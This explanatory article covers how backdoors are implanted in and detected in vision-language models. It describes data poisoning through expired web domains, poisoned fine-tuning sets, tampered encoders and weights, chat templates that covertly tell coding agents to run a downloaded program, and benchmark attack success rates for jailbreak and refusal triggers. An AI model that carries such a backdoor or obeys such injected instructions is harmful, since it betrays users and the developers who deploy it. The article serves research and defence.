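# Backdoors in Vision-Language Models: How They Are Implanted and Detected in Open-Weight and Closed Systems

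## What is a backdoor in a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input. People use VLMs to caption photographs, search picture collections with a typed description, and ask questions about charts or scanned forms. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. Researchers call the feature the trigger and the behaviour the target behaviour. For example, a VLM with a backdoor might describe street scenes correctly until a certain sticker is in view, and then report a vehicle that is not there.

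The trigger can be in the image, the text or both. The target behaviour can be almost anything the model can output. In the benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025), it ranges from a fixed refusal to an advertisement added to an otherwise correct answer. The model's components determine where a backdoor can be and where an inspector might look for it.

### Models that match and models that write

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image and a piece of text match, but does not generate text. It has two neural networks called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers also called an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, so that an image and its caption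 would receive similar vectors.

Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image in it with every caption. Of the N × N combinations, N are real pairs and the rest are mismatches. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so a single step involves more than a billion combinations. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the mismatches, by minimising the contrastive loss:

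$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

Here s<sub>ij</sub> is the cosine similarity between the vectors of image i and caption j, multiplied by a learned scaling factor. The first fraction is the probability the model gives the right caption for image i, out of all N captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives the right image for caption i. The loss approaches zero as both probabilities approach one for every pair. Once trained, CLIP can sort images into categories without further training. The user writes a short text for each category, and CLIP assigns each image to the category whose text vector is nearest the image's.

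The formula doesn't measure whether a caption is true. Training pulls each image and its caption together either way, so false pairs among the 400 million could teach the model a false association. Adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns is called data poisoning.

Most generative VLMs, which write answers, have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and produces a vector for each. A connector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted patches together with the user's question and produces an answer piece by piece. LLaVA, the model in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), joined CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna with a single trainable matrix. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes the same layout in the later InternVL and Qwen-VL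 series. A generative model that reuses a matching model's image encoder, as LLaVA does, can therefore inherit any fault in that encoder.

The three parts can differ enormously in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a connector of about 50 million parameters to join a vision encoder of about 400 million to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion. They trained only the connector. The combined system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a hard test of questions about images, against 42.3% when it received the questions without the images. A simple classifier could tell an object from its background nearly as well from the connector's output as from any of the language model's 78 layers. If that holds for other models, most of the recognition happens in the encoder and connector, which have less than 0.1% of the parameters, and a backdoor with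 a visual trigger could be there too.

Some newer models have no separate vision encoder. They feed patches of raw pixels almost directly into the language model, which has to learn to process images itself. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found that such models start behind those with an encoder but improve faster. They project that the gap closes at roughly a thousandth of the computation used for a recent flagship model. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, found that the early deficit is mainly in reading. When small models had to give digits that appeared in a document, access to the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with a pretrained encoder, but by only two or three percentage points without one. Larger public models without an encoder, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, do acquire much of the missing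 ability. Because these models have no separate encoder, backdoor detection methods that test an image encoder on its own cannot be applied to them.

### BadNets

The idea of a backdoor in a neural network goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Training was expensive, so many people paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a trained network and adapted it. *BadNets* describes how a dishonest trainer could supply a network that passes the customer's own accuracy test, on images the trainer has never seen, but gives a different answer from an honestly trained network on inputs with some secret property. Its example is a sign detector for cars that works well in general but mistakes a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed limit sign.

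The researchers poisoned training data to build backdoored image classifiers and detectors, none of which had a language component. In attacks meant to turn one handwritten digit into another, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks gave the attacker's label on more than 99.9% of triggered images. On American traffic signs, three backdoored detectors averaged between 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for one without a backdoor. They classified between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. One of them also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign with a physical sticker on it.

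Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when someone builds on another person's model, as is now common. They took a backdoored detector of American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network built from a clean detector. With the trigger present, its score fell to 61.6%, while the clean network scored 70.2%, so the backdoor survived but was much weaker.

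### Four things that are easy to confuse with a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues described such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, where the attacker has to find a weakness that already exists. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger beforehand and arranges for the model to respond to it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

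Backdoors and adversarial examples are harder to tell apart in practice. Models also learn trigger-like associations from ordinary data with no attacker involved, which researchers call natural backdoors. An inspector who finds that a small patch flips a model's answers cannot tell from that alone whether it is an implanted backdoor, a natural backdoor or an adversarial example. Researchers also use the word "backdoor" loosely. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026), a review of multimodal attacks, includes "test-time backdoors" that change neither the training data nor the model, which makes them adversarial examples under the definition above.

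A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around the restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous. Jailbreaks exploit gaps in safety training, and people find new ones by trial and error. A backdoor can have the same result, since its target behaviour may be to drop all refusals when the trigger appears. The two have different causes, but a transcript of the conversation may not show which one was responsible.

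Prompt injection exploits applications that put untrusted material in the same input as trusted instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will later process. For a VLM, the instructions can also be words inside a picture. Any model that reads the injected text and follows instructions too readily may obey it. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, doesn't need to mean anything, and a model without the backdoor would not be expected to react to it.

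A model file can contain ordinary malware, because some file formats allow a file to run code as soon as a program loads it. The malware can then infect a computer before anyone uses the model. Security scanners can search for such code, but they don't detect a backdoor in the weights, which consists of numbers among millions or billions of others. Code that ships with a model and changes its answers when a trigger appears is both malware and a backdoor.

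### What the numbers in the literature measure

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. It can mislead on its own because the behaviour may also occur without the trigger. *BackdoorVLM* includes compliance with harmful requests among its target behaviours, but one of its two unmodified models complied 35.6% of the time and the other 7.5%. An attack success rate of 40% would be much stronger evidence of a backdoor in the second model than in the first. Careful papers therefore report the rate both with and without the trigger.

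Researchers also report performance on clean inputs, such as accuracy on questions or a quality score for captions, because a backdoor that ruins the model's normal performance is not hidden. However, *Meta-Research on Backdoors* found that some papers omit the loss of clean accuracy, and that "attack success" may mean a shift in search results in one paper and compliance in generated text in another. Percentages from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

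To see how the measures relate, suppose a tester has two generative VLMs, one of which has a backdoor whose target behaviour is to answer "ambulance". The tester shows both models 1,000 photographs of traffic, none containing an ambulance, and asks which vehicle is in each one. The tester then repeats the test with the trigger added to every photograph.

| Answers out of 1,000 | Unmodified model | Backdoored model |
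|---|---|---|
| Correct, clean images | 912 | 909 |
| "Ambulance", clean images | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, triggered images | 905 | 31 |
| "Ambulance", triggered images | 3 | 962 |

The backdoored model has an attack success rate of 96.2% with the trigger and 0.3% without it. Its clean accuracy is 90.9%, against 91.2% for the other model. With 1,000 images, a score of this size varies by about 0.9 percentage points from one sample to the next by chance, so a gap of 0.3 points is too small to show a real difference between the models.

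A larger clean test would hardly help, because the score depends only on clean images, and the two models behave alike on those. Suppose the trigger appears by accident in one ordinary photograph out of ten million. A test of 1,000 photographs then has about a one in 10,000 chance of including it, and a test of a million has about a one in ten chance. Even if the test did include it, the tester would see only one more wrong answer among tens of thousands. Only the lower half of the table reveals the backdoor. Researchers who implant their own backdoors can fill in that half because they know the trigger, but a person who has downloaded a model doesn't know the trigger and can't.

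Detectors try to work without that knowledge. They assign a suspicion score to each item, which may be a training example, an incoming image or a whole model. Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of bad items caught against the share of clean items wrongly flagged. The AUC equals the probability that a random bad item scores above a random clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

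Once a user sets a detector's threshold, the false positive rate (the share of clean items flagged) matters more than the AUC. With a 1% false positive rate, a detector would discard about four million good pairs from CLIP's 400 million training pairs. In a collection of 10,000 models of which ten have backdoors, it would raise about 100 false alarms and at most ten true ones. Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of poisoned pairs or backdoored models at the low false positive rates these uses require.

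### Degrees of access

Which of these tests an outsider can run depends on what the provider hands over. The possibilities form a rough ladder.

| Access | What the outsider gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | The model's written answers | Trying inputs and comparing replies |
| Output with probabilities | Answers, with the probability of each word or label | Seeing a pull towards some answer before the answer itself changes |
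| Embeddings | The vectors an encoder gives to images or texts | Checking whether unrelated inputs land suspiciously close together |
| Fine-tuning access | A copy that the provider trains further on the outsider's examples, while keeping the weights | Observing how behaviour shifts under new training |
| Weights | All parameters, and with them every internal activation | Searching for triggers by optimisation, recording activations, altering parts of the model |
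| Weights with training data and code | The materials for repeating the training | Looking for the poisoned examples themselves, and retraining without them |

The levels of access do not always come in this order. A service built on a CLIP-like model may return embeddings but no text, and a company may offer fine-tuning without revealing probabilities. A closed model, which outsiders can use only through its provider's interface, may be at any of the first four levels.

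Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and see outputs. For open-weight models, white-box access means access to parameters and internal activations. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more strictly. Their white-box attacker also knows the training data, and they call an attacker who has the parameters but not the data "gray-box".

That distinction matters because an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, even if its developer releases neither the data nor the training code. OpenAI published CLIP's code and weights but not the 400 million image-text pairs it was trained on, so outsiders can inspect the weights but not the training data. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so outsiders can't inspect that part of its training data either. Lee and colleagues recorded the source, licence and checksum of every image they used in supervised training,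 which is more than most developers do. But those records cover only the training of a 50-million-parameter connector between an image encoder and a 743-billion-parameter language model, both of which they obtained already trained.

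## At what points can a backdoor enter a vision-language model?

Few developers make every part of a VLM themselves, and different people may supply the data, the encoder and the language model. An attacker could tamper with any of these, or with the finished model when someone packages, stores or copies it.

| Point of entry | What the attacker must control | Who could notice | Models at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
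| Pretraining data from the web | Some of the pictures or captions that a crawler collects | The dataset's maintainer and the developer; outsiders only if the data is public | Open-weight and closed |
| Fine-tuning data | Some of the examples, or in some attacks the whole training run | The developer, or the customer who supplied the examples | Open-weight and closed |
| A reused encoder or checkpoint | A trained model that other people download and build on | Anyone who downloads it | Open-weight, and closed models with outside parts |
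| Code and settings that ship with a model | Files that tell a computer how to assemble and run the model | Anyone who reads or scans the files | Mainly open-weight |
| Stored weights | Permission to overwrite the file | Anyone with a trusted copy or checksum | Open-weight and closed, but only the provider can check a closed model |

### Pretraining data from the web

An attacker can poison web data without any contact with the model's developer. Carlini and Terzis were the first to study this attack on models like CLIP, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021). They estimated that matching the poisoning rates of earlier attacks on image classifiers would mean altering about a million images in CLIP's training set, which they thought unrealistic. So they assumed an attacker who could alter far fewer images and had no control over training.

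In one experiment, researchers trained small CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of three million captioned pictures from the web. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack success rate reached 50%. Accuracy on clean images did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The backdoor was visible in the image vectors, but only to someone who knew the trigger. Two unrelated pictures normally had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.78 for two pictures with the trigger.

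The experiment assumed that the attacker could get 300 pairs into the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how someone would do that and what it would cost. Many large image-text datasets are lists of web addresses and captions without the images themselves, partly because of storage costs and copyright, so each developer downloads the images separately. The image at an address can change after the maintainer compiles the list. If the owner of a web domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and serve different images to the next developer who downloads the dataset.

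Carlini and colleagues found that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could buy enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they studied for less than $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M, two public datasets. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses and some domains had already expired. To see whether anyone still downloaded the images, the researchers bought a few domains from each dataset. They served no images, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

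The $60 figure corresponds to the poisoning rate in the 2021 experiment, but the attacker there also wrote the captions, whereas the buyer of a domain controls only the pictures. To test whether pictures were enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, whose domains would have cost $1,000 in total, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model misclassified a picture they had chosen in advance 60% of the time. In a second test, they got a safety filter to label a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Each attack targeted one particular picture, and neither used a trigger that works on any picture. The study therefore shows that an outsider can get poisoned images into a dataset of this size and change what a model learns, but not that a backdoor would result.

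The maintainer of a dataset can make such swaps detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture, a short code that changes if the file does. Six of the ten maintainers whom the researchers warned adopted hash checks. But websites often resize and re-encode pictures, and a strict check rejects these harmless changes too. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million images differed measurably from the originals and would have failed such a check. Hashes also can't detect a picture that was already poisoned when the maintainer first recorded it.

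Closed models face the same risk when their developers train on web data. If a developer keeps its list of sources private, as OpenAI did with CLIP, an attacker can't look up which domains to buy, but outsiders also can't check the data for poisoned pairs.

### The number or the share of poisoned examples

Much of the argument about pretraining depends on whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. For CLIP's training set of 400 million pairs, an attacker who needs 0.01% of the data would have to poison 40,000 examples, compared with 300 if that number is enough for a dataset of any size.

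The largest experiment on this question used only text models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. They had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers note that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the extra clean data.

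The evidence for CLIP is thinner and less consistent. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 while they varied the dataset from 50,000 to three million examples, and the backdoor stayed about equally strong. (They measured strength by how similar triggered images became, since measuring success rates would have meant training far more models.) With only 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor weakened once the dataset grew past a million. The number of poisoned pairs therefore seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, provided the number is well above some minimum, which may rise with the size of the dataset. Their attacks on single pictures also suggest that dataset size matters, since three poisoned examples in three million succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 in a different dataset of 15 million succeeded 20% of the time.

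None of these backdoor experiments used close to 400 million pairs. A generative VLM's language model also goes through several more rounds of training after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive them. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Earlier work on text models is inconclusive. One group found that gibberish backdoors survived two kinds of later training, but in models of at most seven billion parameters. Another found that backdoors persist better in larger models, but had not implanted them during pretraining.

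In its own account of the 2025 study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safety restrictions. It also argues that attackers are limited less by the number of poisoned examples they need than by the difficulty of getting any into the dataset. If so, the work on expired domains is a better guide to the practical risk to VLMs than the figure of 250.

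### Fine-tuning data

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a VLM on a much smaller set of examples, typically pictures with questions and good answers. Papers on backdoors at this stage make very different assumptions about the attacker. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP, assumes the attacker can add poisoned image-text pairs, and notes that some other work also lets the attacker change the training process.

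TrojVLM and VLOOD, two attacks on generative VLMs (models that write text about images), require the attacker to run the training, like the dishonest contractor in *BadNets*, because both change the training objective. TrojVLM changes it to keep the model's answers relevant to the picture, while VLOOD balances clean against poisoned examples to make the backdoor harder to notice. Lyu (2025) reports in a dissertation covering both, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, that they implant backdoors without access to the original training data. VLOOD works even when the attacker's data comes from a different distribution. A person with an ordinary open-weight VLM and some unrelated pictures could therefore make a backdoored copy. These attacks would affect anyone who downloads that copy, but not a developer who trains its own model on a stranger's dataset.

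For a third attack, described in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who only supplies part of a fine-tuning dataset and knows nothing about the model or how its developer will train it. They had in mind a company that combines datasets from many outside sources. The trigger is a contradiction between the picture and the accompanying text, so neither looks odd by itself. Across four open-weight VLMs, the average attack success rate was above 98%, and the attack still worked well at a poisoning rate of 1%. Neither a protective instruction in the model's prompt nor further fine-tuning stopped it.

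A reviewer who sampled the poisoned dataset would have to compare each picture with its question to notice anything. However, people also contradict pictures by accident. Zhong and colleagues mention children who call every tablet an iPad and users who mistake one object for another, and they count such mistakes as a way for the backdoor to activate in ordinary use. These accidental activations also produce complaints that can reveal the backdoor, which an attacker would rather avoid.

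Fine-tuning is also a risk for closed models. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed text model, on poisoned examples through OpenAI's public service. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data, as it had when they increased the clean examples for an open-weight Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000. The attacker here controls part of one customer's file, and the backdoor affects that customer's copy of the model. To poison the version everyone uses, an attacker would have to reach the provider's own fine-tuning data. Developers often buy such data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web.

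This gap is typical of the field. Of the 16 papers that *Meta-Research on Backdoors* surveyed, only a quarter explicitly justified their assumptions about the attacker. A high success rate shows that an attack works given the access a paper assumes, but most of these papers don't address how likely an attacker is to get that access.

### Reused encoders and checkpoints

An attacker can also publish a backdoored model for others to build on, rather than poisoning their data. The model may be a complete VLM or only a part, such as an image encoder. In *BadNets*, a backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish road signs. A backdoored vision encoder may suit the attacker better, because developers often leave the encoder's weights unchanged. According to Zhong and colleagues, visual instruction tuning usually adjusts the connector or the language model and keeps the encoder fixed. This tuning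 therefore leaves a backdoor in the encoder intact. BadVision, one of the earlier attacks they list, puts the backdoor in the encoder for this kind of reuse.

Poisoned instruction data can implant a backdoor even when the vision encoder is kept fixed. According to *Meta-Research on Backdoors*, an attack called VL-Trojan works this way.

A poisoned encoder's backdoor may also stop working when the encoder is used for a new task. In some of Carlini and Terzis's poisoned CLIP models, the backdoor worked when the model classified images by text description but failed in a simple classifier trained on the same model's image vectors. They could not explain the difference. If a developer tests a product built on a reused encoder and finds no backdoor, the encoder may therefore still be unsafe for other uses.

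Anyone who downloads a checkpoint can examine its weights before building on it, so many people might notice a problem. The developer of a closed model can also examine any outside component it uses, but its customers can't, and they often don't know which encoder the product contains.

A poisoned dataset or checkpoint can pass through several developers before it reaches a product. For example, one developer fine-tunes on a public dataset and uploads the result, another compresses it or adapts it for a particular task, and a company connects that version to its own tools. Only the first contributor has to be malicious. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on supply chains after pretraining, reports that in coding agents, which are models that write and run programs, poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker's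 commands run on the victim's computer.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025), which also concerns agents, describes three possible entry points that all lead to the same kind of triggered behaviour. An attacker can poison a dataset, tamper with a checkpoint or, less obviously, tamper with the environment in which a "teacher" model works. Developers often have this stronger model carry out tasks and then train their own model on recordings of what it did. If the environment has been tampered with, the recordings are poisoned even though nobody has touched the dataset directly.

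Parts of the route also apply to VLMs, although these reports are not about them. VLM developers also download datasets and checkpoints, and some, including LLaVA's, train on material that another model wrote. The damage depends on what the product lets the model do. A VLM that only writes captions can give the wrong caption, while one that operates a computer from screenshots could act on the attacker's instructions.

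### Code and settings that ship with a model

An attacker can implant a backdoor without training anything by changing the files that accompany a model's weights. These files include settings and sometimes program code, which a computer needs to arrange the network's layers and prepare the input. Many repositories also include a chat template, a small script that formats each conversation before the model receives it. An attacker can use the code to attack the computer directly, or to add a component to the network that responds to a trigger regardless of the weights. Researchers call the second method an architectural backdoor.

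Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor in the weights as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. A chat template can produce much the same effect without the model learning anything. It can check every message for a phrase and, when the phrase appears, add an instruction that the model follows but the user never sees. Someone testing the model through the affected software would find a trigger and a target behaviour, even though inspecting the weights would reveal nothing wrong.

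This kind of tampering has happened. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that malspark, a security research site, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in November 2026. It found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Three were copies of one small text model, with a chat template that responded to a common phrase by instructing any coding agent in use to download and run a program. The other two had malware at the end of the model file, and their templates made the model offer the user a command that would start it. Antivirus software and the usual scanners for model files did not flag them.

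A few days earlier, the security company JFrog had found a fake language model on the same site whose files stole passwords and keys from any computer that loaded it in a certain way. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) says that Hugging Face disabled the account's repositories the same day and that JFrog saw no sign of a real victim. This was ordinary malware, with no trigger in the model's input.

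In principle this is the easiest entry point to police, because people can read code and templates, and a user can replace a suspicious template without changing the weights. The risk is mostly to open-weight models. Users of a closed model never handle its files, so an attacker would have to compromise the provider or one of its software suppliers.

### Stored weights

An attacker can also skip training and edit the finished weights. This requires write access to the file, for example through a stolen account on a model-sharing site or an insider at the company that stores it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons can give a capable agent model a hidden behaviour, though advanced AI agents can spot such edits.

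For an open-weight model, the simplest protection is a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file. If the developer published one before the attack, users can detect any later change by recomputing the checksum and comparing the two. This doesn't help if the weights already contained a backdoor when the developer computed the checksum, or if the attacker can also replace the published one.

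With a closed model, only the provider can make the comparison, and it has to protect the training data as well as the weights. Banerjee, in the newsletter of the compute policy team at IAPS, a think tank, argues that AI systems are in some ways harder to protect against tampering than conventional software, because they learn their behaviour from data instead of following explicit instructions written by programmers. An intruder who adds poisoned examples to a leading developer's training data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. If the intruder got in before training began, the provider could check every stored file against its records and still miss the tampering.

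### Cases outside research

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of anyone deliberately putting a backdoor in a VLM outside research. The nearest examples are the three text models with malicious templates, where the trigger was in the template rather than the weights. The backdoor researchers found in Conceptual Captions arose naturally.

Searches for poisoned image data have been limited. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. They found one in Conceptual Captions, whose new owner was showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. But about 4.2 million LAION-400M domains hosted at least one changed image, and they examined only a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most changes. The search also could not have caught someone who posted poisoned images on their own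 website before LAION recorded the address, because the domain would not have changed hands. It also dates from 2022, before most of today's VLMs existed.

The lack of known cases is even weaker evidence for finished models. The 2026 scan of Hugging Face covered more than 570,000 chat templates and checked model files for extra data after the weights, so it would not have detected a backdoor learned in training.

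## How often do implanted backdoors work in published tests?

No VLM backdoor is known to have occurred outside research, so the evidence on how well they work comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves. *BackdoorVLM* put 12 published attack methods through the same tests on two open-weight models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about seven billion parameters. The tests used three datasets, including COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs.

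Poisoned examples made up about 1% of the fine-tuning data in the main tests, or roughly 200 examples alongside 20,000 clean ones. Training changed the connector and the language model but not the vision encoder. Three of the methods use a text trigger, five use an image trigger, and four combine the two. The target behaviours fall into five kinds.

| Target behaviour | Harmless example | What counted as success |
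|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | Asked the colour of a bird's belly, the model declines to answer | The reply is exactly the attacker's refusal |
| Malicious injection | The model describes a picture correctly, then adds an advertisement | The reply ends with exactly the attacker's text |
| Jailbreak | The model agrees to write a rude caption that it would normally refuse to write | The reply opens with a set phrase of agreement |
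| Concept substitution | The model says that a banana is waiting at the traffic lights, when the picture shows a car | The reply has "banana" in place of "car" |
| Perceptual hijack | The picture shows a dog, but the model describes the *Mona Lisa* | The reply mentions the main subject of the attacker's picture |

A computer can check these criteria quickly, but they measure wording rather than harm. A jailbroken reply that opens with agreement counts as a success even if it contains nothing useful, and a dangerous reply that opens differently counts as a failure.

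### Text triggers and image triggers

Text triggers were the most reliable. On both models, they produced most of the target behaviours nearly 100% of the time, and those behaviours almost never appeared without them. On Qwen2.5-VL, however, one text trigger caused a perceptual hijack 99.6% of the time but concept substitution only 18.2% of the time, compared with 8.1% without the trigger. This result contradicts the researchers' claim that text triggers were this reliable for every target.

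Attack success rates varied much more for image triggers. The table shows the rates on Qwen2.5-VL when about 1% of the training data was poisoned, with one combined trigger for comparison.

| Trigger | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Concept substitution | Perceptual hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 5.2% | 0.0% | 37.2% | 19.9% | 3.0% |
| Wave pattern over the picture | 14.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 23.4% | 4.5% |
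| Faint second picture over the first | 64.3% | 29.9% | 69.0% | 36.3% | 72.2% |
| One particular whole picture | 94.9% | not tested | 100.0% | not tested | 79.1% |
| Small patch plus text | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 38.8% | 98.5% |

Some of the lower figures overstate the backdoor's effect. The model with the small-patch backdoor also gave jailbroken replies to 15.4% of requests without the patch, so the trigger added only about 22 percentage points. On LLaVA-1.5, the patch and the wave pattern succeeded at most 32.3% of the time, while the best image triggers reached 99.9%.

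The researchers suggest that a model learns a trigger more easily when it covers a large area. Their heatmaps of where LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder focused fit this explanation, but they looked at only two pictures. The encoder focused on the patch when the trigger was a patch, and across the picture when it was a faint overlay, so part of the overlay may be enough to activate the backdoor.

A low score can also come from how the benchmark applied an attack. Shadowcast, which alters training pictures so subtly that they still look normal, scored 0% for concept substitution on Qwen2.5-VL. It is meant to swap related concepts, but the benchmark test was to swap a car for a banana.

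The weakness of image triggers largely disappeared when the researchers raised the poisoning rate to about 5% on LLaVA-1.5. The small patch then succeeded between 65.4% and 99.7% of the time, depending on the target, and the wave pattern between 66.1% and 99.8%. The 1% results therefore don't show that small visual triggers are harmless. Going from 1% to 5% raised both the number and the share of poisoned examples, so these results don't show which of the two matters.

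Concept substitution was usually the hardest behaviour to implant. With combined triggers at 1%, it succeeded 26.5% to 77.5% of the time across the two models, compared with at least 96.2% for every other target. The researchers attributed this to the finer control it requires. The model has to recognise an object and change only the words about it, whereas a refusal is the same sentence every time.

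The benchmark's near-perfect scores are mostly for behaviours that would be comparatively easy to spot once they occurred. A user is more likely to notice a sudden refusal or a description of the *Mona Lisa* than a plausible mistake about one object. *Phantasia*, by Tran and Nguyen, observes that most existing attacks on VLMs produce fixed patterns that are easy to identify. It shows that defences adapted from image-only and text-only models catch several leading attacks, and then introduces an attack whose false answers fit the content of each picture.

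### When a trigger combines text and an image

A combined trigger is supposed to work only when both its text and image parts are present, but in most of the benchmark's tests the text alone was enough. One attack on LLaVA-1.5, which paired a word with a small patch to cause refusals, succeeded 100% of the time with the word alone, 0% with the patch alone and 100% with both. Across all the combined triggers, targets and models, the image part alone never succeeded more than 11.2% of the time. Training for up to five passes through the data, instead of one, did not make the patch matter more.

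One likely reason is that every poisoned example contained both parts of the trigger, so the model could get them all right by responding to the text and ignoring the picture. The researchers therefore trained more versions with added examples that contained only one part and had a normal answer.

This made some backdoors depend on both parts. For one attack that made LLaVA-1.5 comply with harmful requests, success with the text alone fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, while success with both parts stayed at 99.3%. Other backdoors still depended almost entirely on the text. The word-and-patch attack caused refusals 79.1% of the time with the word alone, against 81.7% with both. The researchers conclude that text continues to dominate, since the image alone still almost never worked. But in the first attack the text alone almost never worked either, so the dominance of text depends partly on what the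 poisoned data contains.

A defender who inspects only images could miss both kinds of backdoor. If the trigger combines a patch with certain words, a tester could add the right patch to thousands of pictures and the model would still answer ordinary questions normally. Software that removes suspicious patches from incoming pictures wouldn't help if the attacker's words alone trigger the backdoor.

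Testing text as well as images would catch a backdoor that responds to words alone, provided the tester tries the right words. If the backdoor needs both a phrase and an image patch, the tester has to find the right pair. With 1,000 candidate phrases and 1,000 candidate patches, there are a million pairs to test, compared with 2,000 tests if either worked alone.

Inspecting only the vision encoder has a similar weakness. In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5, the researchers used a small patch as the trigger, poisoned 5% of the data, and varied which part of the model they trained. The patch caused refusals 99.8% of the time when they trained only the encoder and 99.6% when they trained only the language model. In the second case, the encoder was identical to the one its developer had released, so inspecting it would not have revealed the backdoor.

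### What happened to ordinary performance

The backdoored models remained good at ordinary tasks. After an attack with a text trigger, LLaVA-1.5's VQA score, which measures how well a model's answers agree with people's, fell from 76.7 to 75.2, and Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 83.1 to 81.7. The higher scores are for the original models, before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean data might have lowered the scores too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop, if any, the backdoor caused. A user who downloaded such a model as somebody's fine-tuned version would have little reason to suspect a 1.5-point drop.

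Some attacks damaged the model more than others with nearly the same success rate. BadToken, which changes the training process as well as the data, made LLaVA-1.5 refuse 99.9% of triggered requests, but the model's VQA score was 65.6. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same parts of the model on poisoned data made it refuse all of them, with a VQA score of 72.4.

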